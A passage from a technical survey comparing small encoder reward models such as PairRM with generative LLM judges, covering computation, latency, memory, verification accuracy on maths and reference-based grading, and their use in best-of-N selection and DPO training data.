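In best-of-N sampling with 16 candidates, a pointwise model needs 16 passes. PairRM's MaxLogits ranking uses a matrix that compares every pair in both orders, which takes 240 passes. A bubble pass, which keeps only the current winner, takes 15 comparisons, or 30 passes if it reads each pair in both orders.

| Method | Passes | Operations (× 10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM, bubble pass in both orders | 30 | 0.24 |
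| 8-billion pointwise scalar model | 16 | 1.5 |
| PairRM, all pairs in both orders | 240 | 1.9 |
| 8-billion judge, verdict only, bubble pass in both orders | 30 | 4.8 |
| 8-billion judge, 500 written tokens, bubble pass in both orders | 30 | 7.2 |

With the full matrix, PairRM uses slightly more computation than a pointwise model 20 times its size. Pairwise comparison cancels the saving from PairRM's smaller size, because each answer goes through PairRM 30 times and through the pointwise model once. The two methods use the same amount of computation at 13 candidates, and above that the larger model uses less. At 100 candidates, the full matrix takes about eight times as much computation as pointwise scoring.

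The pointwise decoder's representation of the prompt doesn't depend on the answer that follows, so a server can process the prompt once and reuse the result for all 16 answers. This reduces the total from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. PairRM can't reuse the prompt computation because in an encoder the prompt's tokens also attend to the answers.

A bubble pass restores PairRM's advantage, using about a sixth of the computation of pointwise scoring and a thirtieth of that of the judge that writes 500 tokens. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and found that a bubble pass chose well, while MaxLogits overtook it only after more comparisons. They recommend the bubble pass for most uses. For a developer who wants to rank 16 candidates with little computation, the choice of ranking method therefore matters almost as much as the choice of model.

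The two methods also differ in how long the user waits. All 240 passes are independent, so a developer with enough hardware can run them all at once. In a bubble pass, each comparison must wait for the previous winner, which makes 15 rounds even if both orders run together. A knockout tournament also takes 15 comparisons but only four rounds, since the first eight can run at once.

### Why writing is slow

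Writing a token takes much longer than reading one, but an operation count doesn't show the difference. A model that reads a finished 1,000-token text has all the tokens from the start, so the graphics processor (GPU) can load each parameter from memory once and apply it to all of them. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token judgement takes 500 steps in a row, and the GPU has to load the whole model again at each step.

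At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. Suppose a GPU can load 3,000 gigabytes per second and perform 500 × 10¹² operations per second, which are plausible rates for an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU. Loading the model once then takes about 5 milliseconds, so 500 steps take about 2.7 seconds. The arithmetic for the whole judgement would take only 0.05 seconds. The 15 rounds of a bubble pass over 16 candidates would take about 40 seconds.

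Serving many requests together reduces the GPU time per judgement, because the GPU loads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many judgements. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports a test of the generative judge Rubric-RM-8B on vLLM, which batches requests this way. The prompts averaged 914 tokens, close to the example above, and the judge wrote exactly 50 tokens for each. It produced 81,400 tokens in 46.5 seconds, or about 35 judgements per second. Batching helps a developer with thousands of pairs to label, but it helps a user waiting for one answer much less, because the judge still writes each judgement one token at a time.

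### Memory

At two bytes each, PairRM's parameters take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes, and the largest version of RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, needs 64. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the largest RM-R1 leaves only 16 gigabytes free.

A generative model also needs memory for a cache. It stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. The cache for one judgement of 1,500 tokens takes about 0.8 gigabytes, as much as PairRM itself, and the caches for 32 simultaneous judgements would take about 25 gigabytes. Many newer models need less because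 they share keys and values within a layer. PairRM needs no cache because it finishes in one pass.

### Measured speed

In published timings, reward models that write text take longer than those that only output a score, but most of these comparisons involve models that differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues collected several. In one study, a scalar model took 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples and a generative model took 92.5, about five times as long. In another, the scalar model took less than 0.1 seconds per task, while the generative model wrote thousands of tokens and took more than 10 seconds. In a third comparison, which counted tokens instead of seconds, RM-R1 wrote about 900 per judgement on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench, so the 500 tokens in the example are a modest assumption. Liu and colleagues' table doesn't list the hardware, so the ratios are more useful than the times.

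Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, give a fuller account of the computation required, with timings on a single H100. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. To check them, the researchers used either a scalar decoder with 1.5 billion parameters or Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative model that writes out its reasoning about each solution.

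| Step, for 32 solutions to one problem | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Checking with the scalar model | 0.04 × 10¹⁶ |
| Checking once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |

Heimdall used about 76 times as many operations as the scalar model. It is about 21 times as large, so everything else, including generating text, accounts for a factor of roughly 3.6. Size therefore explains most of the difference, as it does between PairRM and an 8-billion-parameter judge.

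Checking solutions with the scalar model took little computation, which left more for writing them. Montgomery and colleagues combined the scalar scores with a vote among the solutions' final answers, and compared this with Heimdall checking each solution twice. The scalar method was more accurate with less than about 22.5 minutes on the H100. With more time, extra solutions helped less, and Heimdall's careful checking began to make up for the time it took. The scalar model needed the vote to do well. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 solutions without a vote, it was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the vote alone.

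### When the judge's share is small

Using a judge that needs less computation saves little if judging is a small part of the total. In best-of-N sampling, the language model must first write all the candidates. Writing sixteen 400-token answers takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 13 × 10¹⁴ with a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many operations each judge adds.

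| Judge | Added to an 8-billion writer | Added to a 70-billion writer |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM, bubble pass in both orders | 16% | 2% |
| 8-billion pointwise scalar model | 100% | 11% |
| PairRM, all pairs in both orders | 125% | 14% |
| 8-billion judge, 500 written tokens, bubble pass in both orders | 469% | 54% |

With the 70-billion-parameter writer, replacing the pointwise model with PairRM's bubble pass reduces total computation by only about 9%. This isn't worth it if the larger reward model picks noticeably better answers. The saving in elapsed time is probably even smaller, because the writer generates candidates token by token, while both reward models only process existing text. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, or a judge that writes long reasons, the choice of judge has the largest effect on total computation.

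A reinforcement learning experiment shows how a large saving in the judge's computation can shrink in practice. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions, using rewards from one of two judges. Both judges checked each answer against a list of about seven or eight criteria. One was an 8-billion-parameter generative judge that wrote a short verdict on each criterion without explanation, and the other was a 1.7-billion-parameter scalar decoder that output the probability that the answer met the criterion.

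| | Scalar judge, 1.7 billion | Generative judge, 8 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Elapsed training time | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

The smaller judge saved more than 22 hours of judging time but only 2 hours and 20 minutes of elapsed time, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the time for writing answers and updating the model hardly depended on the judge. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 0.643 on the final test, compared with 0.594 for the model trained with the larger one, although with only 100 test questions the difference could be chance.

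The generative judge wrote little more than a verdict, but it took 10.7 times as long as the small judge. Its larger size explains a factor of about 4.7. The rest may come from writing a short formatted line for each verdict instead of computing one number, or from how Xie and colleagues ran the two judges. They warn that the ratios apply to their own software and hardware. The small judge was also a decoder, so a developer doesn't need an encoder to get this kind of saving.

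### One-off and recurring costs

How long a developer pays for a reward model depends on its use. *Tiny Reward Models* points out that a large reward model is a one-time expense in RLHF, because the finished language model runs without it. Labelling pairs for DPO is also a one-time expense. At the speed of Rubric-RM-8B in the test above, labelling 60,000 pairs would take about half an hour. Judgements ten times as long might take several hours, but a more accurate judge is usually worth that time for a dataset that a developer labels only once.

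Best-of-N sampling runs the reward model on every request. Filtering a constant stream of new data and guiding a language model while it writes also require repeated judgements. In these uses, even a small saving in computation per judgement adds up, and a slow reward model keeps every user waiting.

The reward model only has to be trained once, and training a small encoder takes little computation. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) puts training at about 6 operations per parameter per token, three times as many as a forward pass, because training also has to compute how to change each parameter. PairRanker's training made five passes over 100,000 prompts, with five pairs per prompt and at most 384 tokens per pair, for a total of at most about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Jiang and colleagues ran it on an RTX 8000, a workstation GPU.

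In the 16-candidate example, PairRM would use that many operations in bubble passes for about 96,000 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 500 tokens would use as many for only 3,200 prompts. A busy service could reach either number quickly, so the computation needed for each judgement soon matters more to it than the computation needed for training.

Generating training data can take more computation than training. Liu and colleagues cite a reward model for individual reasoning steps whose data took 2,457 GPU-hours to generate, while training took about 120. But Xie and colleagues paid only about $2.43 for GPT-4o to label the 500 answers used to train their small judge. Liu and colleagues also note that a reward model may need new data and retraining when the language model it judges changes. Retraining an encoder takes little computation, but new human labels cost the same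 whatever the size of the model trained on them.

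## Which judgements suffer when the model cannot write?

PairRM makes each judgement in one pass, which saves computation but prevents it from writing out intermediate steps. A generative judge can solve a problem itself before judging a proposed solution. It can also follow a standard the developer has just written, give reasons for its verdict, and write more when a case is hard. An encoder has a partial substitute for each of these abilities, but it seems to be at the greatest disadvantage when the judge has to solve the problem.

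The best tests of what writing contributes compare two copies of the same decoder, one trained to output a score and the other trained to write. These tests include no encoder, but the scoring copy has the same limitation as an encoder because it must reach its judgement in a single pass.

### Solving the problem first

Tim pays $60 a month for cable and wants to replace it with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. How much does he save? A language model's solution gives the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8, and the savings as $42. But $10 is the price of each service, so the bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, and Tim saves $34.

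Zhang and colleagues gave this solution to two verifiers, which are reward models that judge whether a solution is correct. The scalar verifier gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct. The generative verifier wrote out the steps, calculated that the bundle should cost $16, marked that step as wrong and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

In a single pass, a model has only as many steps of computation as it has layers. Writing removes this limit, because each token becomes input for the next. The generative verifier can add the two prices, write down the total, take off 20%, write down the result, and compare it with the solution.

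The example comes from a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and Zhang and colleagues trained the verifiers on up to 16 right and 16 wrong solutions per problem. Both kinds of verifier started from the same Gemma models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each verifier then picked the best of 16 solutions to new problems. Gemini solved 73% of these problems with one attempt, and 93.4% when the largest generative verifier picked the solution by averaging the results of 32 written checks on each one.

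GSM8K leaves little room for improvement beyond that, so harder problems are more informative. Zhang and colleagues took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

| Subject | One attempt | Picked by scalar verifier | Picked by generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
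| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The advantage of writing grows with difficulty but stays modest. In abstract algebra, the scalar verifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained. The two hardest subjects have only about 100 questions each, so a lead of 3 points is about three questions. The generative verifier also used far more computation, since it wrote 32 checks of each solution while the scalar one read it once. The advantage looks larger on competition problems, where the generative verifier needed about 5 solutions to match what the scalar one achieved with 32.

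Most of this advantage comes from the written check. When the generative verifier had to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, it only matched or slightly outperformed the scalar verifier. Similarly, RM-R1 scored higher than a version of the same model that output only the verdict.

Two artificial tasks show the mechanism more clearly. In one, a model joins the last letters of a list of words, so "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa". Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of six. A written check goes through the words one at a time, so for a longer list the model only has to repeat a step it has already learned. Averaged over this task and an alphabetical sorting task, picking answers with the generative verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as a perfect verifier would have reached. This is a best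 case because a program wrote the training checks, which contained no errors.

Liu and colleagues find the same pattern across the literature. They report that in some reasoning settings, generative reward models usually beat scalar ones built from the same base model, especially at choosing among sampled answers. They also report that a generative judge's accuracy closely follows its base model's ability in mathematics and code, which makes sense if judging a solution mostly means solving the problem again.

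### Giving the encoder the answer

If an encoder judges poorly mainly because it can't work out the solution, then giving it the solution should fix most of the problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They trained EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter encoder, to read a question, a language model's answer and a reference answer, and to output the probability that the model's answer is correct.

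Many benchmarks mark answers with fixed rules that look for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and compare what follows with the reference answer. These rules fail when a model formats its answer differently. Llama-3 70B broke the required format in over 60% of its answers to open-form maths questions. On multiple-choice tests, the rules ranked Qwen-3 32B about 18 places too low among 36 models.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected those 36 models' answers to 15 tests. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model from NVIDIA, labelled each answer as right or wrong. They trained the encoder on about a million of these labels, which took about 20 GPU-hours. The table compares the encoder with the rules, with a small decoder trained on the same data, and with a large decoder that they only prompted. Each figure is the percentage of answers on which the method agreed with Nemotron.

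| Test | Rules | Encoder, 0.21 billion | Trained Qwen-3, 0.6 billion | Prompted Qwen-3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.0 | 93.5 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.3 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 93.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 88.7 | 96.4 | 87.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD-v2 (questions on a passage) | 72.3 | 89.3 | 84.9 | 81.1 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 67.0 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 80.9 |
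| DROP (questions on a passage) | 77.0 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 |

On GPQA, the encoder comes within 2 points of a judge almost 70 times its size, although its training data included no GPQA questions. On MATH, the two score the same. The encoder takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on an Apple M1, a laptop processor.

These scores mean less on tests that most models fail, because a judge can score well by marking nearly every answer wrong. BLEURT, an older encoder-based measure, seems to have done this, and it still agreed with the labels on 68% of GPQA answers and 85% of answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The encoder's 93.5% on GPQA is far above BLEURT's score, but its 92.5% on AIME 2025 is much closer.

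A reference answer makes hard problems easier to mark. A grader can mark a GPQA answer by checking whether it means the same thing as the reference, without knowing any chemistry or physics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained another encoder without the question to test how much the question matters.

| Kind of test | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.7 | 97.3 |
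| Maths | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Questions on a passage | 89.2 | 84.2 |

The encoder marks answers to maths problems equally well with or without the problems, so it can't be solving them. Including the question matters more for answers drawn from passages, where the same fact can take many forms and the context helps determine which forms are acceptable.

Writing also stopped helping once the judge had a reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues prompted Qwen and Gemma judges with and without reasoning before the verdict, and the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that encoders can compare answers but have trouble judging them when they would first have to work out the right one.

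The labels need some caution because they came from a language model. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. That is a good rate, but differences of a fraction of a point are still not meaningful. The encoder also had an advantage over the prompted judges because it could learn Nemotron's marking habits, such as how strictly to treat partly right answers. This probably explains why the encoder beats the 14-billion-parameter judge by 8 points on SQuAD-v2, where the small trained decoder also beats that judge.

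The small trained decoder allows a rare direct comparison between the two architectures, because it was trained on the same data as the encoder and with the same amount of computation. The encoder was much better on GPQA, but the decoder was slightly better on CoQA and DROP. The decoder has three times as many parameters, so the same computation covers only about a third as many examples. Seeing fewer examples is unlikely to explain the gap on GPQA, because an encoder trained on only 100,000 examples was already about as accurate on multiple-choice and maths questions as the fully trained encoder.

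A reference answer helps only on tasks that come with one, such as exam questions and many training problems. A user's new question doesn't come with one, and a request for a poem has no single right answer. A developer could have a strong language model write one solution and use it as the reference for every candidate, but the encoder would then reward any candidate that repeats the strong model's mistakes. The encoder also judges only whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches it through invalid steps would probably pass.

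Generative models can also benefit from reference answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses generative verifiers with reference answers for reinforcement learning in a range of subjects, and trains the verifiers without written step-by-step reasons.

### When a scalar model beats a reasoning judge

Some results seem to show that a judge gains nothing from writing. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a scalar reward model for questions about images by adding a two-layer scoring network to Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter decoder that takes both images and text. They compared it with R1-Reward, a generative judge of the same size that writes out its reasoning.

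BaseReward beats R1-Reward on two of three benchmarks, by 91.8% to 80.6% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench and by 82.2% to 71.9% on VL-RewardBench. It loses on Multimodal RewardBench, by 72.8% to 82.2%. However, BaseReward was trained on 2.8 million preference pairs and R1-Reward on about 200,000, so the two wins might come from the extra data.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, training every model on the same 200,000 pairs. The table shows those results next to those of the final BaseReward. The table's VL-RewardBench figures are averages over the benchmark's categories, so they differ slightly from those above.

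| Test | Scalar, same data | Verdict token, same data | R1-Reward, same data | BaseReward, 2.8 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 75.6 | 73.1 | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 64.5 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 72.8 |
| … maths | 78.5 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| … coding | 49.3 | 55.5 | 79.6 | 50.3 |
| … safety and bias | 42.9 | 75.3 | 99.6 | 81.5 |

With equal data, which model does better depends on the benchmark. The scalar model scores higher on VL-RewardBench, even on its reasoning questions (68.6% vs. 63.8%). The reasoning judge is far better on coding and safety, where the scalar model does no better than guessing.

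Unlike the scalar model, the reasoning judge was also trained on example judgements written by GPT-4o, and then with reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, it scored 95.7% on safety but only 57.4% on coding. Most of the gain on safety therefore came from writing judgements after training on GPT-4o's examples, while most of the gain on coding came during reinforcement learning.

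Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspect that generative judges do well on safety and coding because of what the underlying model already knows, and that a scalar model could match them with suitable training data. Their results support this for safety, where more data raised the scalar model's score from 42.9% to 81.5%. On coding, BaseReward still scores at chance, but its training data contained no coding preferences, so it is unclear whether it fails for lack of data or because it cannot write.

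They also used both models as the reward in reinforcement learning for a 3-billion-parameter model. BaseReward led on seven of nine scores, mostly by about a point or less, although they claim in the text that it won on all nine. R1-Reward was slightly ahead on MMBench, a general test, and on MathVista, a test of maths with images. Training with either reward model lowered the MathVista score slightly, from 61.8% to about 61%, while a simple rule that compared each answer with the known solution raised it to 63.1%. Adding BaseReward's scores for answers that failed the rule raised it further, to 64.3%.

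BaseReward shows that a large model can judge many things well without generating text. But it is a decoder with 7 billion parameters, so its success is weak evidence about small encoders.

### Small models that can write

PairRM would be a poor judge of mathematics even if writing made no difference, because it is a small model with little knowledge. Looking at small models that can write is one way to separate the effect of these limits from the effect of being unable to write.

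In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 chat models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters to judge answers from RewardBench 2. The models rated answers separately, ranked all four answers to a prompt at once, or compared them in pairs. Average accuracy with each method was below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Wang and colleagues propose a different method, called FLIP, which doesn't ask for a judgement at all. The model receives only the answer and writes the instruction that most probably produced it. The reward is the overlap between the words of this guess and those of the real instruction:

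F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the guess + words in the real instruction).

Suppose the instruction is "Name the animal that symbolizes the U.S." and the answer is about pandas. From that answer, the model might guess that the instruction was "Name the animal that symbolizes China". The guess has six words, the instruction has seven, and they share five, so the reward is twice the shared words divided by the total, 10/13, or 0.77. If the answer were about bald eagles, the model might guess the exact instruction, and the reward would be 1.

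The table gives the averages over the 13 models. For comparison, it also includes the two trained encoders that have published RewardBench 2 scores, averaged over the same four domains.

| Judge | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, rating each answer | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Prompted, ranking all four | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
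| Prompted, comparing pairs | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa (0.4 billion) | 27.7 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 50.3 | 35.9 |
| UltraFeedback encoder (0.2 billion) | 15.8 | 28.8 | 23.1 | 47.1 | 28.7 |

Both encoders have higher averages than small judges prompted in any of the three ways. The difference is largest on maths, where writing should help most. The best prompted judges, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, score only 35.7% on maths, well below both encoders. A small model that can write but has not been trained as a judge is therefore no improvement on a small trained encoder.

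Writing helps a judge only if the text it writes is relevant to the verdict. FLIP does very well on Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, because an off-topic answer leads the model to guess the wrong instruction. It barely beats chance on maths, because a wrong solution usually reveals the problem as clearly as a right one, so the model writes the same guess for both.

Some of the prompted judges' failures probably have little to do with judgement. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked all four maths solutions, it picked the right one only 3.2% of the time. Bad judgement alone is unlikely to explain a score so far below chance. Wang and colleagues limited every method to 512 tokens, and models that reason at length may have run out of tokens before giving a verdict.

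These results cover only models that were not trained as judges, because Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of their main comparison. Small generative models can judge well after training. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to judge tool calls, the requests a language model sends to outside software such as a flight search. They report that these judges beat Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 at choosing the better of two calls.

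The training labels came from a rule that compared each call with a known correct one. For example, a flight search with the right origin and destination but the wrong date scores 2/3. Li and colleagues had first trained a judge to score single calls this way, but it learned to reproduce the spread of scores in the data instead of analysing the calls, so they switched to comparing pairs. They also built the benchmark, and Claude and o3 had no special training for it, so the result shows what a small judge can do in a narrow area it was trained for.

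On the reasoning section of the first RewardBench, PairRM scored 37 points below FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter scalar decoder. FsfairX doesn't write either, so the gap must come from size, pretraining and preference data. In tests with the same base model, writing typically adds a few points, and much more on a few kinds of problem, such as long lists or code.

Data may matter more than size. TinyRM's reasoning specialist, an encoder as small as PairRM, scored 91.2% on the same kind of questions, though it was trained specifically for them. But Zhang and colleagues found that generative verifiers beat scalar ones at 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the advantage of writing persisted in larger models. A complete answer would require comparing encoders and decoders of equal size, trained on the same preferences, with some of the decoders writing before they judge.

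### Criteria given at use time

PairRM has no separate input for instructions, so a developer can't set it to choose the answer that better suits a child. This limit comes more from its training than from its architecture, because a criterion is just more input text, which encoders process well.

TinyRM and Xie and colleagues' small scalar judge show that a model can apply a criterion given in its input without writing anything. The encoder trained by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues is stronger evidence for encoders, because each question came with its own reference answer as a very specific criterion. That encoder also transferred to tests outside its training data, scoring 98.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

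None of these models had to follow a kind of criterion that was missing from its training. A large generative judge is probably better at following new kinds of criteria, because chat models learn from a great variety of instructions. An encoder trained to pick the safer or the correct answer may not choose sensibly when asked for the answer that would reassure a nervous beginner.

When a request involves several criteria, an encoder trained to judge one criterion at a time could score each in a separate pass, and the developer could add up the weighted scores. With eight criteria and the earlier 1,000-token example, a model of PairRM's size would need about 6 × 10¹² operations, compared with 24 × 10¹² for an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 500 tokens. RM-R1 writes its own criteria and weights for each question, but an encoder can't, so someone still has to choose them.

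Small models of both kinds have difficulty judging exact constraints, such as a word limit. In the RewardBench 2 results above, every method scores close to chance or below it on precise instructions, and OpenAssistant's encoder scores highest with 26.9%. A few lines of ordinary code would check many of these constraints better than any of these methods.

### Explanations and what causes a verdict

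PairRM outputs scores without explanations. A generative judge can write that an answer lost because it gave a wrong price or left out a warning, and a developer can check whether it did. But confirming the error doesn't show that it caused the verdict, and a verdict can be correct even when its explanation is false.

Another example from Zhang and colleagues shows the second case. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds the times as 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12% instead of 20%. The generative verifier finds this mistake, but it also marks the correct sum as wrong, saying that the 90 minutes should first be converted to 1.5 hours, which the solution had already done. The verdict is right, but a student who relied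 on the explanation would look for an error in the sum that isn't there.

It is harder to find out whether an explanation causes the verdict. Verdicts can improve without the reasons improving, as happened in the STEP-GRM experiments when training used verdicts alone. A developer can test for a causal link by editing the explanation before the judge writes its verdict. If the explanation says that answer A gets the price wrong, the developer can change A to B and let the judge finish. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on that claim.

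Writing before judging doesn't always improve a judgement, because a model that relies on its own reasoning also relies on the mistakes in it. In the comparison with equal data, Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained a model that wrote a critique and then produced a score through an added layer. It reached 62.8% on VL-RewardBench, almost 13 points below the plain scalar model. They blame the quality of the critiques.

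A developer can test which sentences affect an encoder's score by removing one sentence from an answer and running the comparison again. If removing the claim about vision loss greatly changes the score for the sickle-cell answer, the score depended on that claim. Repeating this for 30 sentences takes PairRM about as many operations as an 8-billion-parameter judge needs to write one 500-token judgement. The method shows which sentences matter but not why, and removing a sentence can leave an awkward text that the model scores unreliably. It also works on generative judges, but takes more computation.

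### Spending more on hard cases

An encoder does the same amount of computation on every text of a given length, however hard the judgement is. A generative judge can write a longer check or several independent ones. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging two written checks beat using the single most probable check at all three model sizes, and that accuracy kept rising with more checks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* applies the same idea to general questions as well as mathematics, by sampling several judgements from DeepSeek-GRM and combining their scores.

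Running PairRM again on the same input gives the same scores, so a developer who wants more than one run can offer has to swap the order of the answers or average several different models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores of two scalar models and reached a mean of 82.6% over three image benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for the better model alone. Using two models doubles the computation for every case, easy or hard.

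It would be more efficient to let a small model handle the easy cases and send the rest to a larger judge. Liu and colleagues suggest such cascades for systems that process large volumes. The small model then needs reliable probabilities to identify the hard cases. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made their encoder's probabilities almost perfectly calibrated by dividing its raw scores by 1.75. For a raw score of 3, for example, this correction lowers the probability from 95% to 85%.

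Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried a cascade that applied the fixed rules first and used the encoder only when the rules found no answer to extract. This takes less compute than running the encoder on every answer, but accuracy on questions about passages was only 75.2%, compared with 73.0% for the rules alone and 89.2% for the encoder alone. Most of the rules' errors were on answers they extracted but compared wrongly, and the cascade could not correct these because it never passed them to the encoder.

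The same could happen between an encoder and a generative judge. The scalar verifier in the streaming example gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999, so a cascade that passes on only uncertain cases would have accepted it. Zhang and colleagues chose that example to make a point, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Before relying on a cascade, a developer would have to measure how often the small model is confident but wrong.

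## How well do the two kinds work for choosing answers and training models?

A reward model is useful if it leads to better answers by some other measure. For PairRM, the usual measure is AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

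### Picking one answer from sixteen

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used PairRM to choose one. They did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and with versions of it already trained on PairRM's judgements. Lengths in the table are in characters.

| Model | Win rate, one answer | Win rate, PairRM's pick | Length, one answer | Length, PairRM's pick |
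|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11 | 22.45 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
| Snorkel's version | 26.39 | 29.97 | 2,736 | 2,616 |
| SPPO version, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 2,163 | 2,174 |

Choosing answers with PairRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.6 to 5.3 points. The chosen answers were shorter than a single answer in two of the three cases and about the same length in the third, so the gain didn't come from choosing long answers.

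The test may overstate how well PairRM chooses answers, because PairRM learned partly from GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues also didn't have a generative judge choose from the same 16 answers, so their results don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by using the smaller model.

### PairRM in place of GPT-4

PairRM can also estimate how good a language model is overall. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used PairRM to estimate how often its summaries beat human-written ones. Earlier researchers had used GPT-4 as the judge. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose PairRM because it cost less and because, after comparing the two judges on 256 summaries, they concluded that its win rate was a good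 proxy for GPT-4's.

This is a favourable case for PairRM, which was trained on human preferences between summaries and scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on such pairs in RewardBench. Two judges can also produce similar win rates while disagreeing on many pairs. If each prefers the model's summary in 60 of 100 pairs, they could agree on as few as 20. PairRM may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of a summariser but not to decide which individual summaries to keep.

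### Snorkel's recipe for training data

The company Snorkel AI used PairRM to train Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, the second model in the table above. Wu and colleagues followed the same recipe in their own experiments:

1. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current language model.
2. Compare the answers with PairRM and average each one's scores against the five.
3. Take the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and the lowest as the rejected one.
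4. Train the language model on these pairs with DPO, then repeat with the new model and new prompts.

Each of the three rounds used a third of the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and nobody had to write or label any answers.

Snorkel's model raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 17.11% to 26.39%. The ordinary win rate rose further, from 14.72% to 30.22%, but the average answer also became 63% longer. The added length probably accounts for much of the difference between the two gains.

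Taking the best and worst of five gives DPO pairs with a clear difference in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested adding nearly tied pairs. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse at almost every setting, and the same happened with summaries. However, it kept the trained model closer to its starting point.

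They also changed DPO so that it could use ties. One version replaces the Bradley–Terry probability with

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B − α), where α = log 3.

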